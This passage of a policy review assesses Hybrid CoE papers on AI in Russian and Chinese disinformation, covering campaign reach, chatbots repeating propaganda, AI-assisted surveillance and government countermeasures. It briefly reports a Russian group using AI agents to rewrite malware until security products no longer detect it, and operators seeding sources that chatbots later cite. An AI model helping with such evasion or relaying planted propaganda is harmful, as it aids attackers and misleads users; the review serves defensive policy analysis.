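Hanhijärvi finds that most AI-assisted operations from China and Russia drew few views, shares or replies from real users. However, a footnote in the paper cites a pro-Chinese network of more than 30 YouTube accounts that had drawn over 120 million views by the time the Australian Strategic Policy Institute exposed it in December 2023. Hanhijärvi gives the network as an example of videos with AI-generated voice-overs and says that the Chinese company behind it was probably acting for the government.

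Both statements can be true, because "most operations" refers to the number of operations, not viewers. If one network receives 120 million views and fifty others receive a few hundred each, most operations have failed, but a great many people may still have seen the propaganda. The YouTube figure doesn't identify the viewers and may include bots, and people can watch a video without changing their minds. Still, a case this large deserved discussion in the main text.

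Counting engagement also misses people reached through outlets or services that the operation doesn't run. Chinese operators used AI to write long anti-American articles in Spanish and placed them in mainstream Latin American outlets, whose readers would not appear in any count of false accounts' followers. A Pravda page with no visitors can still reach someone through a chatbot's answer.

Hanhijärvi warns that the volume and aggressiveness of the Russian efforts give them "considerable potential" to influence societies. This is a forecast based on how much the operators do, and the paper has no evidence of effects to support it. Hanhijärvi also points out that heavy news coverage of weak campaigns can make Russia look more influential than it is. Leaked documents show that Russian disinformation contractors treat attention from Western media as a "metric of success", so even exposing a failed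 campaign may help them.

Much of the evidence in Paper 29 comes from companies that sell AI or track misinformation. OpenAI's reports are a main source on Chinese operators' fake comments, translations and planted articles. Google and Microsoft supplied other cases, and NewsGuard supplied both the Pravda claim and the description of DeepSeek's chatbot as a "disinformation machine". AI companies can see what operators type into their systems, so outsiders have no real substitute for their reports. But each company sees only its own customers' activity and decides which cases to publish.

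Careless operators are probably also easier to catch. Hanhijärvi observes that Russian operators use public models without much concern for security. Operators who run an open model on their own computers, or use a Chinese service, are largely invisible to American companies. GoLaxy became known only because someone leaked its files. The published record may therefore understate how much China uses its own AI.

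### An addition or a structural change

In Strategic Analysis 36, published seven months after Paper 29, Sigurðardóttir and Cvetko divide AI's effects into three clusters of capabilities. "Generate and amplify" means shaping what a society perceives, "probe and exploit" means penetrating digital systems, and "sense and target" means directing effort. They conclude that AI adds tools but also "structurally alters existing threats". The subtitle, *How AI empowers the existing adversarial playbook*, is more modest and would almost fit Paper 29.

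The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Hanhijärvi left out the entire second cluster. It also helps to define a structural change as one that alters who can run an operation, what defenders can do about it, or how the message reaches people. Doing the same work faster or more cheaply is an addition.

By that standard, the case for structural change is strongest in "probe and exploit". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. When they had, the agents rewrote the malware and retested it until the products no longer detected it. People still chose the targets. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognise an attacker's tools, and Anthropic says this loop could take that advantage away, "at least in theory". Google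 Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) reported that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous teams of agents.

"Sense and target" has changed in a similar way, because fewer people can now monitor many more targets. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that a religious affairs intelligence office in China had replaced "many teams of analysts" with a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In Mali, one consultant built a system that assembles dossiers from mobile phone data. Both are cases of surveillance, not of messaging aimed at voters, but they support Hanhijärvi's concern about the monitoring of individuals. Domestic AI is evidently not required, since Anthropic found people linked to the Chinese government using its own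 American model, Claude.

The evidence for structural change is more mixed in "generate and amplify", the cluster closest to disinformation. By the standard above, cheaper text, voices and video are additions, even in very large quantities. Help with planning comes a little closer to structural change. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reports that all three countries have used chatbots to plan large propaganda campaigns. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, called this "a significant evolution in the threat", because the tools can help foreign actors choose audiences and make their interference more effective. Drozdiak adds that it was unclear whether anyone was using these tactics against the midterms at the time.

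Influence operations that run without human direction would clearly be a structural change. Cyberattackers have moved far toward this, and nothing obvious stops propagandists from doing the same, but Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence in 2026 that they had. The closest example in Paper 29 is GoLaxy's use of adaptive conversations, the results of which are unknown.

Chatbots are a better candidate for a structural change, and they have become more important as a channel since Hanhijärvi's data collection ended. Someone who sees a false story on an unknown website can check where it comes from, but a chatbot may restate the story in neutral prose, without context, under the name of a company that the reader trusts. The reader then no longer sees the original emitter in Mazzucchi's chain. GDI says that 60 per cent of searches now end without a click, so many readers never reach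 the source. The problem extends beyond Pravda. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that researchers found mainstream chatbots citing an outlet under EU sanctions. This changes how propaganda reaches people, so "structurally" seems fair for this part of the first cluster.

Otherwise, Paper 29's more cautious conclusion still fits the evidence better. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says it is still an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

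## What the papers recommend and who has used them

Papers 14 and 29 both end with advice to governments. Mazzucchi wrote Paper 14 (2022) mainly for armed forces, and Hanhijärvi wrote Paper 29 (2026) for policymakers and practitioners who work against disinformation.

| Subject | Mazzucchi, Paper 14 | Hanhijärvi, Paper 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | NATO, the EU and European countries | Governments of the Euro-Atlantic region, with companies and civil society |
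| Detection | States' own tools for finding and countering deepfakes | AI tools for finding misleading information, under human oversight |
| Organisation | New doctrine and dedicated, trained staff | Cooperation across sectors, and more exchange between governments |
| Law | Probably no legal way to restrict the technology | Comprehensive regulation and robust norms |
| Foreign models | None | Taiwan |

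In its summary of Strategic Analysis 36, Hybrid CoE complains that regulation has failed to keep pace with AI, but it recommends nothing there.

Mazzucchi makes the clearest case for training. Armed forces' teaching on influence has mostly covered psychology and traditional media, so their specialists now need to learn about AI as well. Mazzucchi is vaguer about doctrine, calling for "major updates" without naming a rule or procedure that should change. Mazzucchi also asks whether democratic armed forces could ethically use AI-forged content, even in open war, but does not answer the question.

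On detection, Mazzucchi wants states to be able to tell whether a video is a deepfake, while Hanhijärvi wants AI to help people find, document and attribute misleading information, whether or not AI produced it. The second task is harder to automate because a program can search a video for traces of forgery, but has to compare a claim with facts from elsewhere to judge it misleading. Hanhijärvi therefore warns that AI is not a "silver bullet", and that fact-checkers still do best when they combine AI tools with human judgement.

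Hanhijärvi is less clear about attribution. Paper 29 lists as a risk that AI could make misleading content harder to detect and attribute, and as an opportunity that it could make attribution quicker and easier. Both could be true, since attackers and defenders can use the same technology. But Hanhijärvi offers no evidence on who gains more, which a government would want to know before paying for AI attribution tools.

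Hanhijärvi's call for regulation is partly about geopolitics. China wants to lead in AI ethics and standards, and Russia works through the BRICS group of states, where some organisations have already adopted its code of AI ethics. Whoever sets the norms can influence which systems companies build and what safeguards they include. Mazzucchi expected little from the law because AI is not inherently military equipment. The EU has since passed its AI Act, which prohibits some uses and requires labels on synthetic content. But a Russian operator running an open model has no reason to label anything, so regulation is likely to affect the companies that supply AI and carry the content more than the operators.

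### What governments already do

Hybrid CoE published Research Report 15, a survey of existing defences by Jakub Kalenský and Hanhijärvi, in October 2025, five months before Paper 29. The report draws on the Centre's annual workshop and on a questionnaire about tools and policies against disinformation, which the Centre sent to its participating states and to the EU and NATO. According to openparliament.ca, Kalenský told Canadian parliamentarians that practitioners at the workshop compare what works, what doesn't and what is missing.

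Hybrid CoE reports that many good countermeasures are in place, especially for raising public awareness, and that a few countries use innovative tools that others could copy. But it also reports that many practitioners believe their work is under-resourced, that authorities seem to lack established ways of cooperating with the non-governmental sector, and that states do less to limit or punish perpetrators than to warn the public about them.

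The complaint about resources warrants some caution, since people who run a programme tend to want more money for it. The gap in punishment seems more reliable, because respondents can report whether a measure exists without judging how well it works. Hybrid CoE's summary of the findings does not mention AI, and none of the gaps is specific to it. A ministry with too few analysts, or with no contact at a fact-checking organisation, has much the same problem whether or not a video is synthetic.

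Research Report 15 makes some of Paper 29's advice look incomplete. Hanhijärvi asks governments, companies and civil society to break down the silos between them but proposes no mechanism for doing so, although the survey had found that one was missing. Most of the companies that detect AI-assisted operations are American, and the United States had left the Centre a month before Paper 29 came out. The paper's policy section does not discuss punishing perpetrators.

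NATO StratCom COE, the NATO-accredited strategic communications centre in Riga, published *Counter FIMI The Case for Disrupting Hostile Actors*, which covers deterrence, retaliation and the risk of escalation, and has a section on Taiwan's broad approach. Hanhijärvi recommends learning from Taiwan because it deals with large volumes of AI-generated content, but does not say which Taiwanese measures European governments should adopt.

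### How concrete the advice is

Neither Mazzucchi nor Hanhijärvi gives a cost, a deadline or a measure of success. Both address so many bodies that no particular one is responsible for anything. Some generality is reasonable in papers for 35 countries with different institutions, and Hanhijärvi says that no single solution fits all of them. But an official who accepted every recommendation would still have to decide what to buy, whom to hire and how to measure the results.

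These recommendations leave much open, as deepfake detection shows. In an invented example, an agency checks 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, with a tool that catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine videos. The tool flags 95 fakes and 495 genuine videos, so about five out of six alarms are false. Any tool will have the same problem when fakes are rare among the videos it checks. False alarms can also do harm, as with the genuine video from Myanmar. A usable recommendation would specify an acceptable rate of false alarms and say who reviews the flagged videos. Hanhijärvi insists on human oversight, which is a step towards this.

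States would also have to keep paying to update their detectors. Mazzucchi expected GANs to help with detection, but a GAN's discriminator learns from its own generator's fakes, not from those of newer diffusion models. A detector built in 2022 might miss many current fakes if the state stopped funding updates.

Success is harder to define for influence than for detection. Mazzucchi acknowledges that nobody can precisely assess what an influence operation achieves, and says this is one reason some commanders are reluctant to run them. Defenders have the same difficulty, because a government that cannot estimate the harm a campaign did cannot tell how much of it a countermeasure prevented. Kalenský told the Canadian parliamentarians that the Centre had published a report on the impact of disinformation campaigns because participating states "frequently struggle" with the question. Jeangène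 Vilmer's earlier study for the Centre, on effectiveness, observed that not every initiative against disinformation can be called effective. The two AI papers do not assess whether their own proposals are effective.

Romanishyn, Malytska and Goncharuk give more specific advice in *AI-driven disinformation* (2025). They suggest that lawmakers could require watermarks on AI-generated media and require automated accounts to disclose that they are automated. They also suggest that social media companies may need to verify the identity of political advertisers and of accounts with a large reach, and they acknowledge that this would reduce privacy and anonymity. An inspector could check whether a company had taken these steps, but that would not show that the steps worked, since a hostile state's accounts are the least likely to disclose that they are automated.

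The vagueness may come partly from the concept the Centre exists to study. In *Assessing Information Ecosystems* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Wanless and Raluca Csernatoni argue that "hybrid" is useful as policy shorthand but does little to suggest practical action. Many European governments have set up offices for hybrid threats, but they write that most of these offices lack the capacity and authority to do what their governments ask of them, partly because departments compete. Advice addressed to "European countries" may therefore end up with an office that cannot carry it out.

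### The objection to a focus on AI-made content

Ali Fisher, a researcher on extremist and state-linked networks, thinks much of the debate about AI is about the wrong question. Fisher spoke in Vienna on 22 April 2026, at a panel that the Austrian Institute for International Affairs organised with the Austrian defence ministry. *Hybrid Threats, the role of AI and EU responses* (Barnsback, 2026) summarises the discussion and does not mention Hybrid CoE, so the objection is to the AI debate in general rather than to the Centre's papers.

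Fisher calls this tendency "AI tunnel vision". A post or video matters only if it enters a network of people, reaches the intended audience and changes what they do, and none of this depends on whether AI made it. A government that looks only for AI-made content will miss effective propaganda made by humans. If it also treats every synthetic item as important, it will spend time on material that hardly anyone sees.

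Fisher's examples came from jihadist groups. During Ramadan, al-Qaeda reportedly produced about ten hours of new video and Islamic State about three and a half, with little or no use of AI. In another case, identical copies of a file appeared almost simultaneously on Telegram, Signal, WhatsApp, websites and file-sharing services. Fisher inferred that the operators had coordinated the release before uploading anything. Once the main audience has received such a file, removing it can only clear away remaining copies. A tool that identified the file as synthetic would not have stopped it from spreading.

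The Pravda network illustrates the objection, because nearly all of its articles are copies and a perfect detector of AI-written text might pass most of them. The articles matter because search engines and chatbots find them. Research on ordinary social media users also supports the objection. Romanishyn and colleagues cite a 2018 study of about 126,000 chains of posts on Twitter, which found that false news spread farther and faster than true news because of people rather than bots. They also cite experiments in which users shared fewer false headlines after a prompt to think about accuracy, which does not require knowing how a headline was written.

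But other evidence gives some reason to care about the technology. Romanishyn and colleagues also cite a study of 14 million tweets in which bots played a disproportionate role in the first moments of a false story's spread. At the Vienna panel, Miron Lakomy of the University of Silesia described extremists who use AI to place a known propaganda video on a television screen inside an artificial room. Moderation systems that look for exact copies may then miss it. Lakomy added that many terrorist organisations are wary of synthetic content because it could undermine their claim to tell the truth. If their followers do care whether a video is real, exposing a fake can reduce its effect, which is a use for detection that Fisher's argument leaves out.

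Paper 14 had anticipated much of Fisher's objection. Mazzucchi traces how a message travels along a chain from emitter to receiver, describes reaching a large audience as a major hurdle for influence operations, and calls the digital literacy of the population "the major issue". Yet none of the paper's recommendations addresses literacy or how messages spread, and the only technical capability it calls for is deepfake detection. Fisher's criticism therefore applies much more to the paper's advice than to its analysis.

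Hanhijärvi has a better answer, since the tools in Paper 29 are meant to find misleading information of any origin, and he recommends that governments combine them with conventional countermeasures. Hanhijärvi also recognises that most AI-assisted campaigns reached few real users, but Paper 29 has little on why some audiences accept a false story and others reject it. Fisher would start with that question, and would have a government decide what behaviour it hopes to see, listen to the communities that hostile actors target, and build trust before trying to correct anyone. This is a sensible corrective, though Barnsback reports no test of whether it works, and its success would be at least as hard to measure.

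### Use by others

Other institutions do use the Centre's general work on hybrid threats. A briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) presents the 2021 conceptual model as a way to detect threats earlier and strengthen resilience. Sikora, Savoia and Schafer (2026) quote the Centre's definition of hybrid threats at the start of *Europe's Other Battlefields*, a survey for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank. They then select one case from each EU country using their own criteria, which include five types of incident ranging from information operations to covert political funding. Even a direct quotation may therefore have little effect on the work that follows it.

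These passages by EPRS and by Sikora and colleagues do not draw on the AI papers. There is no confirmed case of a government, the EU or NATO adopting any of the papers' recommendations. Officials may still have used them, since nobody appears to have traced the papers' citations systematically.

The 2026 papers have also had little time to influence policy. Hybrid CoE published Strategic Analysis 36 on 15 October. Paper 29 came out in March, the same month the EU Council adopted wide-ranging conclusions on hybrid threats, so any similarity between them would be weak evidence that the paper influenced the Council. Paper 14 has been out for more than four years, but its main technical recommendation was not unusual. Mazzucchi noted that states and large technology companies were already paying for deepfake detection, so a ministry that bought a detector in 2023 could have got the idea from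 many places.

Paper 29's clearest link to a national authority is that an analyst from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency helped shape it at the September 2025 workshop. Government officials may also pick up the Centre's ideas at its workshops and exercises without ever citing a paper.
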